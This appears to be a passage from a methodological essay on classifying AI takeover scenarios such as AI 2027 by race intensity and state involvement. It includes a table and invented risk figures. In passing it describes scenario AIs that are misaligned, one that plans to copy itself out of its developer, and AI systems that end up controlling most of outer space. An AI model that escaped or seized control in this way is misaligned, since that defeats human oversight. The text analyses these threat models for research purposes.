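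Anyone comparing scenarios should therefore record race intensity at least twice, once before a misaligned AI has any influence and once when people make the key decision. If they also note what changed it in between, readers can tell whether the cause was a theft, a government's secrecy or the AI's advice. Without both measurements, a scenario in which rivalry leads to takeover would look the same as one in which an AI creates most of the rivalry itself.

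### Five scenarios classified

The table applies these tests to five endings. Its last two columns are judgements about what would probably have happened, since most of the stories don't describe a version without a race.

| Scenario | Race intensity at the decision | State involvement | Decision affected | Without the race | Role of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another alignment failure story (2021) | High between the United States and China | Military customer and regulator | Whether to shut down the automated economy | Stopping is less costly, but many people may not want to | Condition |
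| Brain in a box | Not stated | Not stated | Whether to build or release the AI so soon | No difference after release; perhaps more care before it | Unclear before release, none after |
| AI 2027, race ending | High; DeepCent is two months behind | Joint manager | Whether to keep using Agent-4, then whether to arm Agent-5 | Takeover is less likely | Condition, and perhaps a cause |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | The same at the vote | Joint manager, then soft nationalization | How long to test Safer-4, and which alignment method China uses | Both countries have more time | Partly a cause of China's misaligned AI, but no takeover follows |
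| AI Futures Project, competing AIs (2026) | High; the United States falls behind China | Security partner, then joint manager | Whether other governments run Agent-4 | Escape is harder, but other governments still fear the United States | Condition |

In the race ending, racing is mainly a condition, because Agent-4 is already misaligned when the committee votes. OpenBrain's haste may have contributed to the misalignment, which would make racing a cause too. The evidence for this is weaker, because the company could have made the same training mistake without a rival.

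Racing looks more like a cause in the slowdown ending, where China ends up with a misaligned model because it rushed. With more time, its researchers might have found a better alignment method, as the Americans did. People keep control in this ending, so a list of takeovers alone would omit the clearest case of racing helping to make a model misaligned.

In the 2026 scenario, the race helps Agent-4 mainly because China sends spies to steal it. Agent-4's fallback plan, to copy itself out of OpenBrain, is a backup cause, like a second gunman who shoots only if the first doesn't, but it is much less reliable. Ending the rivalry between the United States and China would have less effect on the later decisions of countries such as Brazil and India, which aren't in the race.

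### Where careful coders would disagree

Two coders, the researchers who assign these values, could read the same story carefully and fill in the table differently. For "Another alignment failure story", one might attribute the pressure mostly to companies and shareholders, and another to China. The story supports both readings, so coders should record commercial pressure and rivalry between states separately.

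A coder's rating of race intensity can also depend on the kind of delay they have in mind. When the president refuses a treaty in AI 2027's race ending, the United States could lose its lead by pausing alone, but not through a verified pause on both sides. One coder might therefore rate the intensity high and another fairly low. Coders could avoid this by always stating whether the rival would pause too.

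Brain-in-a-box scenarios are often described without any mention of a race. For these, "not stated" is a more accurate entry than "none", which would imply that the writer had considered a race and deliberately left it out. If enough coders entered "none", their tables would seem to show that sudden takeovers happen without races, when the information was only missing.

State involvement can be just as hard to code. In the 2026 scenario, the American government ends up jointly managing Elaris, while more than a dozen other governments run a model that no company sold them. Those governments don't fit anywhere on the scale from regulator to owner, because they have no part in the project that built the model. A single entry for "the state" would leave out either the American government or all the others.

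The coders might not even agree that the 2026 scenario contains a takeover. People keep Earth under an American-led world government, but two misaligned AI systems get three quarters of outer space. A coder who thought the most consequential decisions about the future were those about space would say that AI systems had taken over, because they make most of those decisions. A coder who cared more about who governs people would say that humans had kept control. More detail in the story wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is as much about values as facts.

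Researchers could measure the problem by having several people independently code the same scenarios. Each coder could cite the passage that supports each entry, so others could check whether a disagreement came from the text or from the definitions. If coders regularly disagreed about a column, nobody should draw conclusions from small differences in it.

### Why state involvement needs its own column

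It would be simpler to combine racing and state involvement into a single "geopolitics" score, and the two often do rise together. But a combined score could lead to bad advice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that strong government involvement makes people less likely to deploy a model despite warnings, because officials can order a company to stop. The probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 without a race and from 0.7 to 0.5 with one. With the other numbers as before, the risk of takeover would be:

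| | Little state involvement | Strong state involvement |
|---|---|---|
| No race | 4% | 2% |
| Race | 14% | 10% |

In this example, government involvement reduces the risk whether or not there is a race. If officials withdrew and the race continued, the risk would rise from 10 to 14 percent. A researcher who combined racing and government involvement into one score could miss this. The score would be lowest with no race and little government involvement and highest with both, and the risk rises from 4 to 10 percent between those two cases. Geopolitics would therefore look dangerous, and keeping governments out of AI projects would look like a sensible precaution.

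The combined score also fails to distinguish the other two cases. A joint project of several governments with no serious rivals would get a middling score because state involvement is strong. Two private companies racing each other from mutually hostile countries, whose governments mostly leave them alone, would get a similar score because racing is intense. Yet the joint project might have plenty of time to investigate a suspicious model, while the companies might have almost none.

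State involvement could easily raise the risk instead. Officials might impose so much secrecy that the people who would have recognised a warning never see it, or they might push a reluctant company to deploy. If strong involvement raised the probability of deployment during a race from 0.7 to 0.9, the risk would be 18 percent instead of 10. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart only if they record what the government did separately from how close its rivals were.
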